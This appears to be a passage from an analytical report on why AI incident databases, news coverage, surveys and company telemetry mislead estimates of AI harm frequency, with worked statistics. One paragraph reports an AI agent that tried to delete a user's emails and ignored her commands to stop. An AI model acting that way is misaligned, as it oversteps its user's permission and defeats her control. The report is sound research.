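### How news and contributors shape the collection

Journalists choose which harms to report before any contributor or software can record them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the press is likely to report incidents that are surprising or controversial, and that only a very small fraction of those reach the AI Incident Database. *RiskNet* (2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, about 37 times as many as the AI Incident Database holds. Some of the difference may come from looser criteria or from software that splits one event into several.

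The press covered the incidents in the same dataset unevenly. Thirty per cent had a single report, two thirds had between 2 and 20, and the remaining 3.5 per cent had more than 20. Casual news readers will mostly encounter that last group.

An analyst can't reliably correct for heavy news coverage of some harms by giving less weight to incidents with more reports. Entries in the AI Incident Database have between 1 and 58 reports each, but Richards and colleagues explain that the reports for an incident often come from one prolific contributor, so the number depends on that person's effort as well as on the coverage. One contributor described stopping the search when new articles had nothing interesting to add, or when time ran out.

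A few contributors and outlets therefore strongly influence what the database contains. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents as of May 2024. The *Guardian* was the most common source, with 143 reports, followed by the *Verge* with 95 and the *New York Times* with 94. In AIAAIC, the United States accounted for 47 per cent of incidents and India for 2.3 per cent. This twentyfold gap is clearly not a reliable measure of how often AI harms people in each country, but a table of harms by type can mislead in the same way and be harder to recognise as misleading. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, also warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

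One editor's curiosity affected the counts in a recent batch of entries in the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and decided to search earlier local coverage too. Political influence is the second-largest category in the batch, with 25 entries to 27 for scams, but 14 of the 25 concern Kosovo. Without them, political influence would fall to joint sixth.

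Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harms occur. His search probably improved the database as a collection of cases, since it preserved local reports that foreign readers would otherwise have missed. But it also made the database less reliable for estimating frequencies, because no one did a similar search in most other countries.

Journalists' interests also change over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project published on the database's blog without peer review, grouped the incident reports by topic. Robot accidents formed a distinct cluster from 2015 to 2018 and then declined sharply, which the students took as a sign that journalists had turned to other subjects. Robots may also have become safer or less common, and the reports alone cannot rule that out. Coverage moved to social problems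 such as predictive policing, and then to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds similar shifts in the OECD's own monitor. It sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise, some fall, and others come and go. A share can fall even while the harm grows, if coverage of other themes grows faster. Someone who used these shares to set priorities could drop a problem just because another had become more newsworthy.

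News selection also makes it hard to tell when experts are overlooking a risk. *AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) extracted about 3,000 distinct risks from some 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. The researchers compared these with risks from the academic literature and with the AI Incident Database. Developers focused on technical problems such as bias, while academics focused on broader effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among recorded incidents.

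One explanation is that the experts have overlooked something important. Another is that fraud passes the filters more easily than most harms, because it has an identifiable victim, often a known sum of money, and sometimes a celebrity's face. Both could be true. The incidents show that fraud belongs on the experts' lists, but they aren't enough to determine how high it should rank.

### What a rising count measures

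The AI Incident Database's count for 2024 was 233 incidents, and its count for 2025 was 362, an increase of 55 per cent. It would be natural to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts mix three quantities, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × inclusion probability

A 55 per cent increase in any one of them would produce the same rise if the others stayed constant. The same rise would also occur if use doubled and harms per use fell by 22 per cent, even though AI would have become safer for each user.

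ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million in January 2025 to 850 million that December, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. Unless harms per use fell steeply, the total number of harms from chatbots probably rose too. But the AI Incident Database also covers cars, cameras and hiring software, whose use grows at different rates, so estimating danger per use requires a separate measure of use for each technology.

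The amount of editorial work also changed. The database added 101 entry numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 over the next three months (Atherton, 2026). The batch of 148 that included Kosovo was larger partly because editors were working through older reports. At least 37 of its entries describe events dated 2025, and one describes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. A count of 2025 incidents made before May 2026 would have missed all 37. Comparing two years is fair only if editors had similar time to find each year's incidents.

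The effect of attention is harder to isolate. According to the OECD's monitor, incidents and hazards have declined as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more coverage. This suggests that general interest in AI accounts for part of the rise in such counts. The declining share doesn't show that harm is falling relative to use, because more articles about AI companies' finances would also lower it.

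*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a statistical model that accounts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google searches as a measure of public attention. If searches about a topic and its incident count jump together, the model can attribute part of the jump in the count to attention. But a serious new harm would also make people search for it, so the adjustment could remove some of a real increase.

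Comparisons over longer periods have the same weaknesses. TIME reported that incidents in which people misuse AI, for example to run scams, had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. But Chen and colleagues found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of limits on data collection, so the eightfold figure probably exaggerates the rise. Reports of discrimination may have fallen because employers and banks improved their software, or because journalists moved on to newer stories.

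Collecting cases from social media avoids the bias of newspaper editors' choices but introduces another, because people who use agents for technical work and post about it are far from a random sample of users. The Loss of Control Observatory searches posts on X for cases in which AI systems act against their users' wishes. Its count nearly doubled in July 2026. A typical case might be the agent that, according to the AI Incident Database, tried to delete a Meta alignment director's emails in February and ignored her commands to stop.

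The number of users rarely doubles in a month, so a jump this sudden more likely comes from changes in the systems, in what people post, or in how the Observatory searches. Atherton mentions that several notable developments involving AI agents occurred, or received further reporting, near the end of July. Such news could prompt people to post about failures they would otherwise have ignored, but the developments could also be a sign that agents had become more troublesome.

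To help separate these explanations, the Observatory could check when the events described in the July posts happened. If many happened in earlier months, attention would be the more likely cause. The Observatory could also follow a fixed group of users who log every failure, whether or not they consider it worth posting.

### When memory and the database share a source

The proposal to show raters incident frequencies assumes that a record can correct memory. It can when the errors in the record have a different source from the errors in memory. The mortality statistics that Combs and Slovic used met that condition, because death certificates don't depend on what newspapers print. But news coverage is largely why a rater remembers a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and largely why the case is in an incident database. She has probably never heard of the software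 that underpays benefit claimants, and it is probably missing from the database too.

Statisticians describe this as correlated error. Suppose that two measurements are equally reliable, that their errors have variance σ², and that those errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are independent (ρ = 0) but reduces it by only 5 per cent when ρ is 0.9, so the extra measurement then adds almost nothing. The psychological effect could be worse, because a rater who suspects that her memory is biased may stop doubting it once she sees a chart that matches it. She would then be more confident in an estimate that is no more accurate than before.

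This seems to be the most serious objection to using incident counts as a corrective, but incident databases do remove one source of salience, repetition. A month of news coverage may make an incident stand out in a rater's memory, but a carefully edited database counts it once, the same as an incident that only one local newspaper covered. The counts could therefore help correct raters who overestimate a harm because they have heard about the same case fifty times. The OECD's monitor is less effective at this because its four-day window lets a long-running story enter repeatedly.

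Raters also remember things they have experienced themselves, not just what they have seen in the news. Users see a chatbot's everyday mistakes firsthand, so a rater's errors about those may differ considerably from the database's. The errors are probably most similar for harms that people know only from headlines, which are also the ones raters most need help with.

The strength of the correlation is unknown. Researchers could measure it by asking people to estimate how often several AI harms occur, then comparing their answers with database counts and with an independent source, such as compulsory crash reports for self-driving cars. The objection would hold if raters and the database erred in the same direction. Otherwise, the counts would be more useful than the objection implies.

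Incident databases share many of their sources, so a second one is not an independent check on the first. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined all three databases to study 1,331 incidents involving children. It still found that the material was skewed towards acute and socially alarming events, and that every case had reached the record through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none through a child's own account. It also notes that the databases may record related events separately, so a harm that appears in all three could look more common than it is.

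News and databases can also reinforce each other. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, used the term availability cascade for a process in which a worry spreads because people who hear it find it more plausible and some of them repeat it. People may join in because they take others' concern as evidence or fear looking callous if they disagree. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on chemical waste, where they argued that people were more alarmed than the evidence of harm to residents justified.

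A cascade involving an incident database might begin with a few newspaper stories about deepfake scams. Contributors read them, notice similar stories and submit those too. The count rises, a newspaper reports the increase, and more people look out for scams. The AI Incident Database says the *Guardian* has already relied on its analysis in this way, to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". There is no evidence that this article led to more submissions, and fraud may well have grown as much as the article suggested. But a later rise in the count would only weakly confirm the article's claim, because the article could have helped cause the rise.

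Kuran and Sunstein proposed, among other remedies, an accessible scientific database so that people would depend less on popular perceptions of risk. Showing frequencies to raters is a similar idea. A database would interrupt a cascade only if its contents came from somewhere other than the coverage driving the cascade.

The people who run these databases admit that they rely on news, and their main defence is that nothing better exists for most harms. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that American law requires the aviation industry to report incidents and accidents, but AI systems had no comparable requirement. The database therefore began with cases notorious enough for the popular or research press, and the methodology presents them as representative of "public incidents" only. The OECD similarly calls reported incidents a "useful starting point". Paeth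 and colleagues add that missing information hasn't stopped aviation or cybersecurity from learning from incidents, and that some uncertainty would remain even if reporting were compulsory.

News reports are worth collecting because they cover many kinds of harm in many countries and often describe the victims and circumstances in more detail than an official form would. Mengesha and colleagues, who include the founder of the AI Incident Database, argue that under-reporting is so widespread that a database gives a reasonable lower limit for most harms, even if it counts some incidents twice. A lower limit of ten cases could be enough to convince a government that a harm it had assumed to be hypothetical is real.

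The defence does not justify ranking harms by the counts, because you can't tell from lower limits which of two harms is more common. In the invented example, at least 106 shocking replies and at least 40 unfair credit decisions did occur, but ranking the harms by those numbers gives the wrong order.

Counts are safer for comparing harms that have similar chances of being recorded. If two kinds of robotaxi collision in the same city are equally likely to reach the database, the ratio of their entries is a fair estimate of the ratio of the collisions, no matter how many of each are missing. Mengesha and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare one harm across two years, assuming that the bias in reporting stays constant. A rater comparing robotaxi collisions with unfair loan refusals can't assume that the bias is the same for both.

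## Harms that leave no incident: diffuse, cumulative and unreported cases

Some harms have almost no chance of entering an incident database, so analysts can't estimate them by adjusting the counts. Some of these harms involve no distinct event, as when doctors slowly lose a skill because software does the work for them. Others go unrecognized, as when a rejected job applicant can't tell that an AI system was involved. In other cases, people know what happened but don't report it. A better reporting system would do much good only in this last case.

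### Harms with no event

A diffuse harm spreads thinly over many people or a long time. Examples include the loss of skills, the gradual disappearance of jobs from an occupation, and the environmental damage from running data centres.

Incident databases exclude most diffuse and cumulative harms by definition. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They point out that both databases define an incident as a single event. A decline in critical thinking, which researchers could measure only over months or years, is therefore unlikely to appear in either. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, while AI systems' use of physical and human resources contributed to three.

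Li and colleagues chose not to guess at long-term effects because generative AI changes too quickly. They did not, for instance, treat each copyright violation as a step towards artists losing their livelihoods. This choice made their classification more reliable, but it limits their figures to short-term harms.

A diffuse harm sometimes gets into an incident database because it leads to an event journalists can report. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission forms, and the closures made the news. If a magazine keeps its form open and an editor spends an extra hour a day rejecting such stories, the harm leaves no record.

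These omissions also skew the data on who is harmed. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Li and colleagues conclude that users get the benefits of generative AI while others bear most of the harm. But they add that several of the missing harms, including psychological addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users. A rater who saw only the incident figures could easily conclude that chatbots are fairly safe for the people who talk to them.

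Environmental harm is hard to record for a similar reason. When Richards and colleagues sorted the AI Incident Database by who or what was harmed, their category for nature covered explicit cases, such as a monitoring system that missed poachers who went on to harm rhinos, but left out the general environmental impact of using AI. Including that impact would have put every incident in the category and made it useless for comparing them.

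Severity ratings don't solve the problem either. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which its AI Incident Tracker uses, has five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. MIT warns that because the scale rates individual incidents, it doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. If software underpaid 20,000 benefit claimants by £5 a month, they would lose £1.2 million a year in total, but each claimant's loss would probably be rated negligible. Multiplying frequency by severity would still give the right total if a database included all 20,000 losses, but a database is more likely to include none of them.

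In *Artificial intelligence and its "slow violence" to human rights* (2025), the legal scholar Sue Anne Teo argues that AI damages human rights gradually and out of sight. She borrows the term slow violence from writing on environmental justice, where it describes harms such as the effects of toxic waste. She describes this damage at three levels. Individuals become less able to understand what an AI system has done to them or to hold anyone responsible. The reasons for having particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, begin to weaken. Even human dignity, the idea on which the whole human rights framework rests, does not easily account for some of the new problems.

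If Teo is right, reports could become less frequent as the harm gets worse. People who grow used to constant monitoring, for example, may stop thinking of it as a violation of their privacy and so never complain about it. Her argument gives an organiser a good reason to include the erosion of rights in a list of harms, but raters can't use it to decide where to rank that harm, because it is conceptual and doesn't estimate how large the damage is.

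Researchers can measure some diffuse harms by looking for a change in a population instead of an event. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. In those, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced.

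The study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain some of this fall. It still provides much better evidence of skill loss than an incident database could. Doctors also missed adenomas before the software arrived, so no single missed adenoma could have shown that anything had changed.

### What the record of harm to children leaves out

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* shows how a focus on events can shape our understanding of a whole field. It classifies each of its 1,331 incidents by the main harm to the individual child, where the reports allow it.

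| Main harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 |
| Psychological harm | 409 |
| Loss of autonomy | 135 |
| Physical harm and health | 85 |
| Privacy and security | 75 |
| All other categories | 40 |
| Too little information to classify | 112 |

Sexualisation accounts for 316 of the 475 incidents in the first row, and sexual exploitation for another 131. Many involve "nudification" apps, which generate a fake nude image from an ordinary photograph. The psychological harms are more varied, with 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use, 69 of self-harm and 66 of deteriorating health. The researchers had a code for desensitisation but did not apply it to any incident.

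They warn against reading these figures as evidence that sexualisation outweighs emotional dependency or subtle persuasion. Parents, police and journalists can recognise a fake nude image circulating in a school as an event, but dependency develops in private, often with no moment when anyone would think to report it.

In one of their cases, a 14-year-old boy formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers recorded the harm as loss of life, and its main cause as over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. They note that a conversation like this can end in harm without any single message breaking a safety rule. If another child withdrew from friends and family after months of similar conversations, the case would probably never reach a newspaper or court.

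The researchers argue persuasively that there is an undercount, but they did not measure one. The 79 incidents of compulsive use show that slow harms can enter the record, perhaps because a lawsuit or an investigation gives journalists something to report. Even if the databases undercount dependency, it is not necessarily more common than sexualisation, because they could be missing most cases of both.

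### Decisions in which the AI is invisible

A refused loan, job or benefit is a dated event, usually with a letter, but it rarely enters AI incident records because it tends to fail the first two of the six filters, detection and attribution.

Telling applicants about the software might not reveal how many of them it harmed. Suppose that 1,000 qualified women apply for jobs through a screening system that undervalues their experience. A fair system would interview 100 of them, but this one selects only 80. Of the 920 women rejected, 20 would have had an interview under the fair system, but neither they nor the employer can tell which 20, because each rejection looks reasonable by itself. If the rejection letters mentioned the software, all 920 women might suspect it or none might, and a count of complaints would be wrong in either case.

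This kind of harm becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, and that person is usually not a victim. One entry that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to company filings began when a researcher ran photographs of professional basketball players through emotion-detection software from Microsoft and Face++. Both products assigned more negative emotions to the Black players than to the white players. The test showed that the software was biased, but not whether anyone had used it to make a decision about a person, so an incident like this could represent no victims or thousands.

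### Harms that people know about and don't report

Users of AI and victims of scams have their own reasons not to report incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that secret use of generative AI at work or in education is probably common but seldom reported, because users hide it. Scam victims may not report because they are embarrassed or doubt that it would get their money back.

Companies are often best placed to know what went wrong, but they seldom volunteer the information. In 2023 the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from the organisations behind incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had such a response.

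Financial law gives some companies a stronger reason to disclose risks. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, though many of the statements were generic.

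*Whose Risks Count?* tested whether the companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their systems were later involved in. It divided harms into 24 types and matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. A filing counted as covering an incident if it mentioned the same type of harm, even if it didn't mention the event. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about harmful content before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, so its filings covered that incident. They did not cover the changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent.

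In half of the cases, the company disclosed the type of harm neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. The companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

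The 2 per cent figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the harms. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the filings covered about 42 per cent of social system harms. But that measure is very generous, because it counts a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem. Even by this measure, coverage was lower than for system failures, which stayed at 67 per cent.

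The researchers' explanation is that companies mention a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. A person injured by a car can sue its manufacturer, but when disinformation makes a whole country's public debate slightly worse, probably nobody has a claim. If this is right, diffuse harms are less likely to be reported both because they produce no event for journalists to cover and because they create no cost for investors. The researchers looked at filings, not costs, so they can't rule out that companies faced some of these costs and didn't disclose them.

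Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched company filings for individual incidents instead of types of harm. They took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 21 US-listed companies, and checked the filings each company made in the 12 months after each incident. Only four incidents, or 1.3 per cent, were described in enough detail to identify them. For three more, the filings mentioned a related lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278, they contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for the remaining 22, nothing relevant.

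The incidents that companies disclosed were mostly expensive or had led to formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its self-driving car business. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than mild ones, but seven disclosures are far too few to be sure.

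Neither study shows that a company broke the law, because even a terrible harm to one person may be financially trivial for a company as large as Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla also searched only three kinds of filing, so they would have missed an incident that a company discussed only on its website or in a call with investors.

Both studies started from incidents that were already public, so they can't show how many others remain secret. But they make it doubtful that securities filings will fill the gaps in the databases. A company that doesn't tell investors about an incident already in the news has even less reason to disclose one that the press hasn't found.

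### Why multipliers from other fields don't transfer

Researchers in medicine and consumer protection have measured how many known harms go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of systems for reporting suspected side effects. The studies compared reports from doctors and others with fuller counts from other sources. The median estimate was that 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported.

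Fraud is also under-reported. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found in surveys of American consumers that only 4.8 per cent of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses.

If 6 per cent of adverse reactions lead to a report, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports (1 ÷ 0.06). The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 21 for fraud complaints. These multipliers don't establish that AI harms are roughly twenty times as common as the incidents recorded in the databases.

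In the drug studies, the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent unreported, which means multiplying the number of reported cases by anywhere from about 6 to about 50. This is a reason to be careful, because when almost nothing is reported, a small error in the reporting rate changes the multiplier greatly.

AI incident reports also come from a different process than reports of medical side effects. A doctor who suspects a side effect can fill in a form, and the regulator will accept it even if the case is unremarkable. An AI harm usually has to interest a journalist before it is recorded, so the chance of being recorded varies far too much from harm to harm for a single multiplier to correct for underreporting.

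In the earlier invented example, the database had 106 shocking chatbot replies and 40 unfair credit decisions. Multiplying both by 17 would give about 1,800 replies and 680 credit decisions, but the true numbers were 200 and 100,000. This overestimates the replies, underestimates the credit decisions, and still ranks the replies first, because multiplying every count by the same number can't change their order.

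Reporting rates from medicine and fraud are still useful for scale because they show that most cases can go unreported even where victims or doctors have an official place to report them. It would therefore be surprising if AI incident databases, which began without an official reporting channel, caught most of the harms they cover. To estimate how many cases of an AI harm each report represents, researchers would need a fuller count of that harm, as the drug studies had for adverse reactions.

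### Estimating missing cases from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many cases two lists have both missed. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Epidemiologists apply the same idea to lists of patients. The simplest version is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

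Suppose one database has 120 incidents of a certain kind, another has 90, and 60 are in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 90 incidents, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all incidents of that kind, the total is 180, since 120 is two thirds of 180. The databases have 150 different incidents between them (120 + 90 − 60), so 30 are in neither.

The step from "two thirds of the second list" to "two thirds of all incidents" works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases violate this condition because they draw on the same news. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and the press reported 180 of them. If the first database includes two thirds of the reported incidents and the second independently includes half, they have 120 and 90 entries, with 60 in common, as before. The formula gives 180, the number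 of incidents in the news. The estimate leaves out the other 820 because neither database could have included them.

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, about 161 to 198 for these numbers, wouldn't reveal the problem. It accounts for random variation in which reported incidents each database caught, but not for incidents that had no chance of being caught.

The estimate can be too low even for incidents that made the news. Suppose that 80 of the 180 were major stories and 100 were minor ones, and that each database independently records three quarters of the major stories and a fifth of the minor ones. Each then has 80 entries (60 major and 20 minor), and they share 49. The formula gives about 131 incidents instead of 180, because major stories are more likely than minor ones to appear in both databases.

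Other errors push the estimate up. If an analyst misses that 20 of the 60 shared entries describe the same events under different titles, m falls to 40 and the estimate rises from 180 to 270. Differences in scope also raise it, since an event that only one database would accept can't appear in the overlap.

Researchers who combine AI incident databases already have to find these overlaps to avoid counting an incident twice. *Whose Risks Count?* matched incidents across all three major databases and found 9,001 distinct incidents, 6,129 of them only in the OECD's monitor. An analyst could use the same matches for a capture–recapture estimate, but it would be hard to interpret because the databases' shared dependence on news would make it too low, the monitor's broader scope would make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

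A list from a different kind of source would help more than another news database. If hospitals recorded injuries involving AI systems, for example, the overlap with news reports would be a much better guide to what the news had missed. With three or more lists, statisticians can also model some of the dependence between them. But neither more lists nor better models can reveal harms that no list could record, such as the doctors' lost skill and the 20 missing interviews.

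### Asking people what has happened to them

The main alternative to collecting reports is a prevalence survey, in which researchers ask a representative sample of people whether a harm has happened to them. The sample can include people who never told anyone about the harm. The researchers also know how many people they asked, so they can calculate a rate.

Sexual deepfakes of children are a recent example. UNICEF's statement *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives results from a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and ECPAT, a network of organisations against child sexual exploitation. Based on children's reports in national samples, an estimated 1.2 million children or more had images of them manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25.

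Only 447 of the 1,331 child-related incidents, which span more than a decade, involve sexualisation or sexual exploitation. A count of incidents isn't directly comparable with a count of children, because one incident can involve many children. In Almendralejo, Spain, for instance, students used an app to create fake nude images of their female classmates, and this counts as one incident. But the gap between the two counts is far too large for this to be the main explanation. Sexualisation is the largest type of harm in the children's incident data, so even the harm that these databases capture best appears to be mostly missing from them.

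A survey can count only the harms people know about. A girl whose classmates share a fake image of her in a private group may never find out, so the true number of victims could be higher than 1.2 million. Surveys are even less useful for hidden decisions, because a job applicant can't report a rejection she has no way of knowing was unfair. Researchers have to study those decisions by testing the software or comparing its decisions, as in the study of the basketball players.

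Surveys also measure rare harms poorly. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a survey of 1,000 people will probably include no victims. Mistaken answers can distort the estimate more than small samples do. Suppose one person in 1,000 has experienced a harm, and 1 per cent of the others wrongly report it because they misunderstood the question or misremember the date. The survey would then put the rate at about 1.1 per cent, eleven times too high. For a harm that affects one person in 25, the same 1 per cent of mistaken answers would raise the estimate only from 4 per cent to about 5.

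## Frequencies from company telemetry and mandatory reports

A company that runs a chatbot can study harms too rare for a survey because it has millions of conversations. To estimate how often a harm occurs, the company samples conversations or users, and a classifier, usually a language model with written instructions, labels each one. People check some of the labels, and the company publishes the share that received a given label.

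Frequencies from company telemetry have a denominator, which incident databases lack, and they can include cases that didn't interest journalists. But classifiers make mistakes, as survey respondents do, and these mistakes matter most when a harm is rare.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to it.

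| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number with signs of suicidal planning at 1.2 million a week, and the number with signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000. Some users belong to more than one category, so adding the rows would count them more than once. In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

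These figures measure users' distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of the 1.2 million would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To estimate harm, an analyst would also need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reported that its recent changes had cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent, but it didn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 30 per cent to 10.5 per cent, or from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

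OpenAI did publish absolute results from a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which 9 per cent of the new model's responses fell short, compared with 23 per cent for the previous version. The 9 per cent rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million users, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce failures. Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

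A rater who saw "suicide: 1.2 million users a week" in a list of AI harms could easily mistake it for the number of people a chatbot had harmed. The same list might include a few dozen deepfake scams from an incident database, but the two numbers would hardly be comparable.

### Rare harms and false alarms

OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially", partly because small differences in measurement matter a lot when cases are this rare. It compared the problem to medical testing, where false alarms can outnumber real cases.

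An example with invented error rates shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. For 100,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Other users | 499 | 99,351 | 99,850 |
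| Total | 634 | 99,366 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 0.63 per cent of users, more than four times the true share, and only 21 per cent of its flags are correct. In general,

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share, s is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags. A company that knows s and f can work backwards:

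p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

With the right error rates, this formula gives 0.15 per cent. If f is really 0.5 per cent but the company believes it is 0.4, the formula gives 0.26 per cent, and if the company believes it is 0.6, the formula gives 0.04 per cent. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f can therefore raise the estimate to nearly twice the true share or lower it to about a quarter.

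False alarms also distort comparisons between harms. Suppose a second harm is ten times rarer, affecting 0.015 per cent of users, and its classifier is equally accurate. That classifier would flag 0.51 per cent of users, so the first harm would look only about a quarter more common. This resembles the primary bias in people's estimates of causes of death. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of users instead of 0.5, the rarer harm would look more common than the first.

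Checking by hand reveals false alarms much more easily than missed cases. Reviewers who read a few hundred flagged cases would find that about four in five are false alarms. In the example, 15 real cases remain among 99,366 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600, so a reviewer who checked 10,000 of those users would probably find one or two.

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give the sample size or the classifiers' error rates, or say whether it corrected the shares for false alarms. The 0.15 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low, but it still roughly indicates that such conversations are a small part of ChatGPT's use and involve a great many people.

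### Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published more about its methods. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for studying conversations without staff reading them. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups the summaries by similarity. A model then gives each group a title and a description that leave out private details.

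Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, so it can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. In one case it found many accounts asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were a coordinated attempt to abuse the service. No single user would have noticed this, and journalists would probably not have reported it.

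Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. That is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations into broad topics, but weak evidence of how well it handles harms that occur once in a thousand conversations. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. The researchers warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

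They also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, treating a language model's ratings as the correct answers. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their CVs or were working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Errors like these complicate the correction above because f depends on what people use the chatbot for. For example, a popular new fantasy game could raise the apparent rate of violent threats.

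*Clio* was mainly about what people use Claude for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later applied the same system to a harm that develops gradually within a conversation. They searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They called this disempowerment potential. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

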